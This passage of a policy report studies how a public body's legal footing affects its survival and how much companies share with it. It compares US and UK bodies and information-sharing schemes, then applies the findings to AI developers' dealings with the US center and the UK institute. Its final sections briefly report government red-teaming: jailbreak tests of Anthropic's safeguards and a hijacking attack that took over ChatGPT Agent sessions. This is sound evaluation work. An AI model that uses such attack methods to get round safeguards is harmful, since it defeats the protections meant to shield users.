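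Bodies founded by ideologically distant governments were at almost no greater risk of closure, contrary to what the researchers expected. The hazard ratio was 1.001, where 1 means no change in risk. The purpose of a body mattered much more. Regulators were about half as likely to be closed in a given year as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies set up to provide expertise also seemed somewhat safer than representative bodies, but the evidence was weaker.

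Greasley and Hanretty suggested that governments may spare their opponents' bodies so that those opponents will later spare theirs, as in de Figueiredo's model of parties alternating in power. Alternatively, the bodies may adapt to new ministers just enough to survive. The result may also reflect a weak test, since the governing party changed only once during the period, in 1997. The study has no variable for whether a body had a statute. Executive bodies and departments without a minister, which usually have a firmer legal form, faced about half the risk of closure that advisory committees did, but they were also larger and more expensive to close.

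*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, reached a very different conclusion about executive agencies, which have their own chief executives but remain legally part of a department. It covered agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers sought to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be ended, and their replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on government appropriations were somewhat safer.

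The two findings are compatible if legal form matters. A minister who wants a fresh start can close an executive agency quickly because no new law is needed. Closing a more separate body takes more effort, and a new government may not try. The UK institute is not an executive agency but, like one, is legally part of its department, so the results of James and colleagues are probably the better guide to its risks. They imply that a cabinet reshuffle could endanger it as much as an election. The institute had three Technology Secretaries in its first two years, and the second renamed it.

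Advisory bodies have been the easiest to remove. O'Leary (2015) found that they were five times more likely than other types to be on the British government's October 2010 list of public bodies to abolish or merge. Political turnover was not a significant factor in that study either. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) reports that two thirds of the arm's-length bodies that existed in 2010 no longer do, though the government had simply reclassified some of them.

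### Seven bodies compared

The seven bodies below cover the main legal forms, but they are not a random sample, and several are well known because their closure was controversial.

| Body | Legal basis | Who acted, and why | Time from decision to end | Staff and work | After a change of party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | 1972 Act, never repealed | Congress, to cut its own spending | Under a year; closed September 1995 | Staff dispersed; no immediate successor | Yes, in Congress |
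| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | 2021 executive order | Acting Homeland Security Secretary, citing misuse of resources | Immediate; January 2025 | Members dismissed; inquiry stopped | Yes |
| US Agency for Global Media | Acts of Congress | President Trump, to shrink the government | Not abolished; in court for 20 months | Nearly all staff put on leave | Yes |
| Public Health England | No statute of its own | Health Secretary, over its handling of the pandemic | 14 months; closed October 2021 | Divided among three organizations | No |
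| Audit Commission (England) | 1982 Act | Communities Secretary, to save money | Four years and seven months; closed March 2015 | Audit work privatized; other work divided | Yes |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | Ministerial decision | Ministers, to reflect a changed role | Renamed February 2024 | Unit continued; advisory board ended | No |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | 2022 Act | Nobody has tried to end it | No dissolution by regulation before 2032 | Still operating | Survived one, in 2024 |

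Both British bodies without a statute lost their names while the party that had created them was in government. This fits the finding that ministers, as well as new governing parties, put such bodies at risk.

### American bodies that kept their legal basis and stopped working

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on scientific and technical questions, even though the office had a statute and was outside the president's control, two features usually expected to protect a public body. Republicans had won both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget. They left the office's founding Act on the books, so Congress could reopen it by voting money for it. Members have proposed this several times, but three decades later it has not happened. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for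 Congress, took up technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the original specialists had left.

The same Congress eliminated a body more like the US center. In 1993 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used his existing authority to bring biologists from several parts of his department into a National Biological Survey. Some landowners feared that officials would use its findings to enforce the Endangered Species Act on their property, and the House voted to require written permission before surveyors entered private land. Congress never passed a law establishing the body. Babbitt renamed it the National Biological Service in 1995, and in 1996 it became part of the US Geological Survey, which Congress had established by statute in 1879. Lewis counts this as a termination but notes that most of the staff and functions survived the transfer. A statute guaranteeing the body's existence would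 not have addressed the landowners' main worry, which was how the government would use the information.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also depended on voluntary cooperation from technology companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major cyberattacks, and its members were government officials and private-sector cybersecurity experts. The board had no power to demand documents, but Microsoft cooperated with its inquiry into the theft of American officials' emails by hackers linked to China. Its April 2024 report severely criticized Microsoft's security.

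Microsoft cooperated with a legally weak body, even though the result was embarrassing. This is only one case, and Microsoft had other reasons to help, since the government was the victim of the attack and a major customer. In 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress to write the board into statute and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

On January 20, 2025, the acting Homeland Security Secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. This left the Cyber Safety Review Board without members in the middle of its inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The president did not have to revoke the executive order that created the board, which remained in force. A company that had started preparing evidence for the inquiry would have received nothing in return.

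### What a statute was worth in 2025

On March 14, 2025, President Trump ordered seven federal bodies to eliminate every component and function not required by law and to reduce the rest to the legal minimum. One was the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of the international broadcaster Voice of America. Its leaders put almost all the permanent staff on indefinite leave and laid off hundreds of contractors, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

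Congress had established the agency and set out what it should do, which gave employees and press freedom groups strong grounds to sue. They won repeatedly before one federal judge, Royce Lamberth, but had much less success in getting people back to work:

- In April 2025 Lamberth ordered the agency to bring its staff back. An appeals court later overturned that ruling, according to the South China Morning Post, and in September he halted plans for further job losses.
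- In March 2026 he ruled that Kari Lake, the official running the agency, had held her powers unlawfully. Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026) noted that this voided her layoffs of hundreds of employees.
- Ten days later he called the dismantling "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered 1,042 full-time employees back to work, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- On March 31 the appeals court suspended that order. The Washington Times (2026) described the odd result: Congress had funded Voice of America and its employees were being paid, but the administration had told them not to come to work.

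In November 2026 the same appeals court held that the administration had illegally fired Voice of America's director. Federal law allows the director's removal only with an advisory board's approval. Hoyt (2026), in *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*, presented the ruling as a rebuke to an official who had disregarded Congress. The approval requirement was the most specific protection in the statute and held up best in court, but the ruling came 20 months after the president's order.

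The statute mattered because without it the plaintiffs could not have argued that Congress required the broadcaster to operate. But it protected the agency's legal existence much better than its daily work. Testers on paid leave for 20 months would be no use to an AI developer, which could release several generations of models in that time.

The Minority Business Development Agency, another of the seven bodies, is a more direct test of codification because it belongs to the same department as the US center. President Nixon created its forerunner by executive order in 1969, and Congress made the agency permanent in 2021. Under the March 2025 order, the Commerce Department removed most of the agency's staff, and in May a federal court in Rhode Island ordered the department to reverse the cuts. The agency had survived 52 years and seven changes of party in the White House without a statute,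 then faced its worst crisis less than four years after getting one. The statute did not cause that crisis, and it gave the court a reason to intervene. This suggests that the sitting president's attitude matters more than the legal form, and that a statute helps mainly by giving someone grounds to sue.

The March 2025 order did not name NIST or the US center. If a similar order did, the center would be in a worse position than either agency, because no statute requires it to exist.

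### How a statute delays closure in Britain

Public Health England was an executive agency responsible for infectious diseases and longer-term problems such as obesity. In August 2020 Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced its abolition, and staff who were still working on the pandemic learned of it from a Sunday newspaper. The government at first believed that it needed an Act of Parliament to abolish the agency. Dalton and colleagues quote a leaked email in which Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, was pleased to have discovered that this was "total rubbish" and that no Act was needed.

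Closure still took 14 months, six more than Hancock had planned, largely because it was hard to divide the agency's work among several successors. Some of that work fell under the Health Secretary's legal duties, and officials had to find a way to assign those duties to NHS England, a separate legal body. One interviewee estimated that senior managers spent about 20% of their working hours on the abolition in late 2020 and early 2021, during some of the worst months of the pandemic. After the agency closed, its successors competed for the same small pool of public health specialists.

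The Audit Commission, which oversaw audits of local councils and health bodies in England, had a much stronger legal position. Communities Secretary Eric Pickles announced its abolition in August 2010, three months after a change of government. Its legal basis was so complicated that the bill to abolish it did not reach Parliament for three years. Parliament passed the bill in 2014, and the commission closed in March 2015.

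The statute did not protect the commission's work in the meantime. Ministers had scrapped its council inspection program almost as soon as they took office, before they announced the abolition. By 2014 they had ended or privatized most of its functions. One former employee told Dalton and colleagues about having to find ways to persuade people to keep working on projects. Some expertise also depended on keeping different kinds of work together. The National Audit Office inherited the commission's research on value for money, but not the local audits that had supplied much of the evidence for that research. By 2023 the government was planning to recreate many of the functions it had abolished.

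Other cases in the same study show a similar difference in speed:

| British body | Was a new Act needed? | Announcement to closure |
|---|---|---|
| Jobcentre Plus | No | Less than a month |
| Border force, on leaving the UK Border Agency | No | About a month |
| Public Health England | No | 14 months |
| General Teaching Council for England | Yes | 22 months |
| Audit Commission | Yes | Four years and seven months |
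| Hearing Aid Council | Yes | About five years |

The figures for Jobcentre Plus and the border force understate how long closure took, because officials had been planning the Jobcentre Plus merger for longer and the border force kept sharing services with its old agency after the split. The five years for the Hearing Aid Council run from the first proposal to closure.

Such a delay could be valuable to a developer. In the worked example, four guaranteed years of future gains are worth 3.1 today, just enough to cover the set-up cost of 3, while one guaranteed year is worth only 0.9. If a statute delayed the UK institute's closure for four years and the institute kept working normally throughout, a developer could recover its set-up cost even if ministers announced the closure the day after the developer finished setting up access. However, the Audit Commission's experience suggests that a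 body facing closure may not keep working normally.

### Why a parliamentary majority weakens the protection

As Moe and Caldwell note, a British majority can repeal its predecessor's laws. The House of Lords may object, but it can delay most bills by only about a year. In the United States, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate. Dommett and Skelcher (2014) accordingly wrote in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* that parliamentary systems offer more opportunity to reform agencies than the American system does.

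British governments are short of parliamentary time, which can delay the abolition of statutory bodies. The Hearing Aid Council, which regulated the people who sell hearing aids, had a budget of only £1.3 million and wanted to be abolished because its leaders thought its powers were out of date. No one defended it, but its statute kept it alive for years because it was too small to justify a bill of its own. Its staff eventually got two sections added to a large health bill that was already going through Parliament, which one of them called a "lucky break". A statute for the UK institute would probably work in the same way, delaying abolition but not preventing it. Parliament can also shorten the delay, as it did in 2011 when it gave ministers a temporary power to abolish a list of statutory bodies by order, without a separate Act for each one.

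The political risk of abolishing a public body can protect it better than procedure does. Greasley and Hanretty describe how the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, which Parliament had established after a series of food scares. Ministers kept the agency, apparently because its reputation for independence made abolition too risky, but they took away its responsibility for food labeling and for checking that food matched its description. When horse meat later turned up in products sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

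The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no statute and little public following. The government set it up in 2018 to advise on the use of data and AI, and ministers said they intended to put it on a statutory footing later, but they never did. It moved into DSIT, the UK institute's own department, when DSIT was created in 2023. Its independent advisory board ended the same year, and in February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The civil servants kept working, so a company involved in one of its projects might have noticed little difference, but the outside experts had gone. Parliament had no vote on any of these changes.

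The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is the strongest British attempt to solve this problem in advance. Its founders wanted it to fund risky research that might take many years to succeed, and the ten-year bar on dissolving it by regulation gives researchers some reason to believe that it will still be there. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 left it in place, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since there is no sign that the new ministers wanted to close it. The bar limits only the minister's power to make regulations. No British Parliament can prevent a later one from repealing an Act, and the minister is not obliged to pay the grant that funds the agency. A government that wanted to close the agency before 2032 could pass a short bill or, more easily, stop the grant.

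## How legal protection affected company sharing in other industries

Cybersecurity, aviation and environmental regulation offer more direct evidence than the survival rates of public bodies on whether companies share less when the law behind a voluntary scheme weakens, or more when it gets stronger. Companies in all three fields could choose whether to take part in schemes with very different legal backing. Survival rates don't show this effect, because a public body can survive for decades while companies tell it very little.

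| Scheme | Legal position | What was at stake | What happened to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Protections lapsed twice, in 2025 and 2026 | Protection of information | Warnings of collapse; little change that anyone has measured |
| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Department ended it in March 2025 | Existence of the forum, and the protection that came with it | Protected meetings stopped; some companies formed their own group |
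| Airline safety data | Congress added protection in 1996 | Protection of information | Participation grew, but other things changed too |
| Project XL | No clear statutory authority | Power to keep the government's side of the bargain | Few early agreements, at high cost |
| Performance Track | Agency ended it in 2009 | Existence | Hundreds of sites had joined anyway |

### Cybersecurity sharing while the law stayed the same

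The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and each other about attacks on computer networks. Sharing is voluntary and mostly consists of "indicators", such as the internet address behind an attack or the signature of a piece of malware. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the government can't use what companies share against them in regulatory proceedings or release it under freedom of information law. The Act also shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims.

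GAO's *Cybersecurity* (July 2025) concluded that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had helped information sharing. It also noted that companies had no readily available way to share cyber threat indicators before the Act. The Act led the government to build an automated sharing system and legally protected the people using it at the same time, so comparing sharing before and after 2015 can't separate the two effects.

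The years after 2015 are more informative because the legal protection stayed the same while use of the system changed greatly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the system. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

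| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Non-federal participation in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by about two thirds in four years with no change in the law. The inspector general partly blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit members. The volume of sharing depended heavily on individual contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency left. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes that departure to security concerns. Volume recovered in 2024 largely because one private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Because there are only a handful of AI developers, one company's decision could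 change the total just as much.

Protection also didn't remove some companies' fears. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covered 2023 and 2024, when the Act was fully in force. Justice Department officials told the auditors that some companies still worried about antitrust problems and thought cooperating with law enforcement could bring regulatory trouble. Yet senior prosecutors generally could not recall ever using information shared under the Act as evidence.

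### What happened when the cybersecurity law lapsed

Congress had given the Act a ten-year life and then failed to agree on a renewal:

- The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explained to clients.
- It lapsed again for four days before President Trump signed a renewal on February 3, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* adds that this renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date.
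- In September 2026 Congress extended it to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The first lapse lasted six weeks. Companies could still share information lawfully during that time, but they lost the special protections against lawsuits, disclosure and regulatory use (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025).

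Forecasts of how a lapse in CISA 2015's protections would affect sharing differed widely. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, repeated a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence on attacks, expected a short lapse to cause some disruption but probably not to upend the system, according to Friedman (2025), in *Stakeholders expect short-term lapse of CISA 2015 protections, as federal shutdown looms*.

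Three weeks into the lapse, Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) reported that company lawyers were working out what their firms had been sharing and with whom. Some were looking for systems that shared data automatically. One security executive said that companies would be "really reluctant" to share with the government. These accounts show that the lapse changed how companies made decisions, but not how much less information they shared.

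Later assessments were less alarming. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, published in early 2026, the real effect on sharing appeared to have been limited. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Daniel favors renewing the Act, so he had little reason to play down the damage. But this is one informed opinion rather than a count, and the inspectors general's figures stop at 2024.

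Daniel's distinction between existing members and newcomers fits the worked example, because only newcomers still face the set-up cost. If AI developers behave similarly, legal uncertainty would deter developers that have never worked with an evaluation body more than it would drive away those that have.

The lapse was a weak test of whether legal protection affects sharing. It was short, and renewal had broad support in both parties, so companies could reasonably expect the protection to return. It also began just as the federal government shut down, when CISA had already lost many staff. A drop in sharing might have been due more to the shortage of officials than to the loss of legal protection.

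As of early December 2026, the Act is days from expiring again. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress for a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version includes one, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to limit officials' contacts with social media companies. His objection has little to do with cybersecurity sharing, but because the Act has an expiry date, the dispute has kept its future uncertain for more than a year for the companies that relied on it.

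An AI model is a much more valuable secret than a list of suspicious internet addresses, so a developer has more to lose from weak legal protection. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind can easily negotiate their own protection in a contract with the government, which thousands of small organizations can't each do. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reported that companies sharing without the 2015 Act would need complicated legal agreements, and that small hospitals and businesses benefit most from the current system. A general statute therefore probably matters less to a few rich developers than to the companies the Act serves, provided that the government can make binding promises in an agreement.

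### The loss of a protected place to talk

The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 so that officials could meet the companies that run power grids, water systems and telephone networks. American law normally requires outside groups that advise the government to hold open meetings, but CIPAC was exempt. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described how this exemption let companies discuss their weaknesses candidly.

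The Department of Homeland Security created CIPAC by its own decision and ended it the same way. According to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, the department ended it with a notice of March 12, 2025, after a presidential order to cut advisory bodies. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem also ended the department's AI Safety and Security Board, which President Biden's 2023 order had created, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

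CIPAC had lasted nearly two decades, through three changes of party in the White House, before a notice ended it. Nothing replaced the original protection for almost 16 months. A separate brief from FDD (2026) noted that in February 2026 companies still did not know whether CIPAC's replacement would offer the same legal protections. The department announced that replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026, and said it would again bring together companies, police, intelligence agencies and other officials.

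Nobody seems to have measured how much less companies told the government in the meantime. There are some signs that they worked with each other instead. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to work on shared risks. CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity newsletter, linked the alliance to the government's withdrawal. Companies could still share information with each other, but the government no longer had the same role in those discussions.

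Ending CIPAC also ended its legal protection for future meetings. Closing the US center would have less effect on legal protection, because the federal laws that protect trade secrets would remain in force. A developer that meets testers privately under an access agreement also has less need for an exemption from open-meeting rules. CIPAC would be a closer comparison if the government wanted several developers to discuss dangerous capabilities together, because they would then face both open-meeting and antitrust questions.

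### Aviation and who receives the information

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by offering pilots and air traffic controllers limited immunity from punishment if they reported hazards. Many did not trust their regulator with the reports, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It has lasted half a century under an agreement between the two agencies, which suggests that people will report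 to a scheme without a strong statute of its own if they trust the recipient and know that it can't punish them.

Airlines had broader worries in the 1990s, when the FAA wanted them to analyze flight recorder data from ordinary flights and share the results. They feared penalties, lawsuits and embarrassing news stories. In 1996 Congress passed what is now 49 U.S.C. 40123, which bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information if its administrator makes two findings:

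1. Disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, and the information helps the FAA do its job.
2. Withholding the information is consistent with the FAA's safety and security duties.

The protection is not automatic. The FAA set out the procedure for granting it in 2001, in a regulation called Part 193, and extended the protection to flight recorder data and airline employees' safety reports in 2003.

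A handful of airlines had joined trial programs before these protections took effect. By the mid-2010s, more than 40 airlines, which together accounted for nearly all US airline flights, contributed to a shared safety database. This growth is consistent with protection encouraging sharing, but it doesn't show how much the secrecy law contributed, because other conditions changed too. In 2001, the FAA adopted a rule that generally barred it from punishing airlines and pilots on the basis of the flight data they shared. Data analysis also became cheaper over the same years, and airlines could learn more from the database as others joined.

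A dispute over bird strikes is a small test of sharing without secrecy. In January 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese and landed in the Hudson River. Two months later the FAA proposed using Part 193 to keep its bird-strike database from the public, arguing that airports and airlines would otherwise report less. After widespread criticism, the Transportation Secretary rejected the idea and the FAA published the data. Annual reports rose from fewer than 8,000 in 2008 to more than 13,000 in 2014. Publicity from the Hudson landing probably accounts for some of the increase, and companies may have less reason to hide bird strikes because they are rarely anybody's fault. Still, reports did not fall as the FAA had predicted, and business groups make similar warnings about other kinds of information.

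Federal protection also could not keep a program going when employees did not trust their company. In 2008 American Airlines' safety reporting program for pilots lapsed, even though the secrecy law had not changed, because management and the union disagreed about when the airline could discipline a pilot who reported a mistake. An AI developer's engineers could likewise hesitate to tell government testers about a worrying result if they feared their employer's reaction, even if the company itself was protected.

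Aviation differs from AI testing in two ways that limit the comparison. First, the FAA can fine airlines and ground their aircraft, so airlines have a reason to value its promise of leniency. The US center has no penalties to waive. Second, aviation officials can hide the source of a report by removing the airline's name, because dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft. Removing a developer's name would hardly disguise a report about one of the world's three or four most capable AI models. Developers would have to rely much more on limits on who may see the information and how they may use it.

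### Project XL and a government that could not guarantee its side

Under Project XL, which President Clinton announced in 1995, a company would promise to pollute less than the law allowed, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would let it meet some requirements in a different way. But Congress had not clearly given the EPA power to set aside those requirements, and participants joked about the projects being illegal.

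The EPA could promise not to sue a company, but several environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. An environmental group that disliked a deal could therefore sue a company for doing what the EPA had allowed. The agency reduced this risk by writing special rules and permits for individual sites, which took time. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill in 1997 to give such agreements a firm legal basis, but it did not pass.

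The administration wanted 50 projects, but by early 1997, nearly two years after the launch, companies and the EPA had completed only three agreements. 3M had abandoned a proposal for a plant in Minnesota because the company and the EPA could not agree on how to guarantee better environmental results. The program eventually exceeded 50 projects, then stopped taking new proposals in the early 2000s.

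Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek surveyed 11 of the projects for *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999). They found that setting up an agreement cost each company more than $450,000 on average. Most of that came from dealing with the EPA. Negotiating with local residents and environmental groups cost less than critics had supposed. More ambitious and complicated proposals cost more, so the program discouraged the kind of experiment it was meant to attract.

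Legal uncertainty is probably only part of the explanation. Companies and officials also blamed poor management at the EPA, and the survey could not show what the same projects would have cost under a clear statute. But the case suggests that a weak legal basis can reduce cooperation, even when nobody expects the program to close, by raising set-up costs, because the two sides must negotiate terms for each project that a law could have set for everyone.

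A leading AI developer could afford such a bill far more easily than most manufacturers could. The more relevant problem is that one part of government could not make commitments for everyone able to act against the company. Similarly, an access agreement with the US center does not necessarily bind export control officials in the same department.

### Performance Track and what members lost

The EPA created Performance Track in 2000, under its existing authority, to reward sites that did more than environmental law required. Members needed a good compliance record and an independently checked system for managing their environmental effects. They also had to commit to specific improvements and report on them publicly every year. In return, they received public recognition, fewer routine inspections and less paperwork. Later rules let certain members store hazardous waste for 180 days instead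 of 90.

The program survived the change from President Clinton to President Bush and grew to nearly 550 sites. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published an investigation that portrayed it as a public relations exercise. No act of Congress protected the program, so Lisa Jackson, President Obama's first EPA administrator, was able to halt it in March 2009, less than two months after taking office, and formally end it in May.

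Members lost the inspection benefits, the regulatory relief and the label they had used to advertise their performance. They kept the management systems, which many companies also use to satisfy customers and meet international standards. Some former members set up a private successor, the Stewardship Action Council. Members therefore lost less than they had invested, which may help explain why so many sites had joined a program that a single official could end.

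Many sites joined the EPA's Performance Track program, but joining did not ensure deep cooperation. The EPA's inspector general examined 30 members in 2007 and found that only two had met all their commitments. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied the program for years and later wrote *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), found that members did not clearly perform better environmentally than similar sites that stayed out. Members differed more in their interest in recognition and in good relations with government and the public. An AI developer that cooperates mainly for its reputation might likewise sign an agreement readily and then share little that is difficult or revealing.

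Performance Track had little confidential information at stake, so it can't show whether companies would entrust valuable secrets to a body that might soon close. The EPA's Audit Policy is a closer comparison. It reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, and some states have added immunity. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities across the country in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to report themselves where state law gave them immunity, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Legal protection encouraged companies to share damaging information, but a regulator might otherwise have discovered it and punished them. An AI developer that withholds an alarming test result from the US center or the UK institute faces no comparable risk from either body.

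## What developers gave the US center from 2023 to 2026

Seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, but none promised to let the government test unreleased models. By May 2026, five developers had signed agreements to allow such testing, and at least one had supplied models with no safeguards. During those years, Congress passed no law establishing the US center or giving it the power to compel cooperation, and the presidential order that had prompted its creation was revoked.

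This seems to count against the claim that a weak legal basis makes developers share less, but the timing makes the evidence less clear. No other developer publicly signed an agreement for 20 months after the first two, and then three signed on the same day, when the administration was reportedly considering tighter controls.

### Promises made before the center existed

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). They promised to have both insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. But they could choose the outsiders, and they did not say when the government would see a model or which version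 it would see. On the five measures of depth of access, they promised almost nothing the government could hold them to.

Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

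A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But the White House had set up no way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that scored zero had kept its arrangements private or had made none.

### The first agreements and two joint tests

Anthropic and OpenAI first promised the center access to unreleased models in voluntary memoranda in August 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including the California bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. He may well have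 preferred a voluntary federal arrangement to a compulsory state one. California's governor vetoed the bill a month after the agreements, but both companies still gave the center access that autumn.

The center and the UK institute, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. They examined how much the model could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards withstood attack (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each body ran its own tests, and they shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release. They tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way before its release that December, but did not test its safeguards.

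This was real pre-deployment testing, but it was fairly shallow. The testers described their access to each model only as "a limited period" and wrote that longer tests would support firmer conclusions. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Testing a model without those protections is useful for measuring dangerous abilities. The version was also unfinished and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. Even so, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models the center tested.

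The two bodies obtained broad rights to publish their findings. They issued technical reports of more than 30 pages each, although the UK institute withheld its biology findings on Claude. In both reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release.

In the o1 test, cybersecurity experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA also read records of the model's hacking attempts and gave their opinions. Under President Biden, therefore, a developer that let the center test its model was already showing some of the results to an intelligence agency.

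### Early 2025, when the center looked likely to close

The center's prospects were worst between January and June 2025, when journalists were predicting that layoffs would end it. Anthropic seems to have expanded the most demanding kinds of access in those months, though developers should have cut those back first if they cared mainly about how long the center would last.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the company's work with the two governments. Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards ("jailbreaks"). Both bodies tested the filters before release on models including Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, about two weeks before Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the center and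 kept it open. At least some of this work therefore took place while the center's survival was in doubt.

The access went well beyond what the 2024 reports described. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to full. It explained how its safeguards worked, listed their known weaknesses, and showed the testers how its filters scored their attacks. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. One of the testers' attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a simple patch would have left similar attacks possible. But Anthropic described the two bodies' access together, so the US center may not have received all of it.

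According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US center received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. The center found two new weaknesses and combined them with a method for hijacking the AI. The resulting attack could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

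OpenAI gave the UK institute considerably more than it gave the US center, including models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. But the two bodies were doing different jobs. The British testers were trying to defeat OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, which is much easier with that sort of access, so the difference isn't clear evidence that OpenAI had more confidence in the UK institute's future.

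OpenAI called the ChatGPT Agent work "a new kind of collaboration" and dated it to July 2025, the month after the center was renamed. The expected-life theory predicts an increase in access at that point. The timing is only weak support for the theory, because a month is a short time to plan such a project and Anthropic had not waited for the renaming.

A better explanation may be that the benefits come quickly. A company that can fix a serious flaw within a day of learning about it benefits even if the center closes the following week. The threat of federal regulation was also low in early 2025, so fear of a law does not easily explain the access either. The theory that developers cooperate to get expertise fits this period best.

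The evidence is one-sided, though, because most of it comes from the two companies. Both published their accounts on September 12, and both had reasons to advertise good relations with the administration. A developer that had quietly cut back would not have announced it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) has only three short paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

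### Five developers by May 2026

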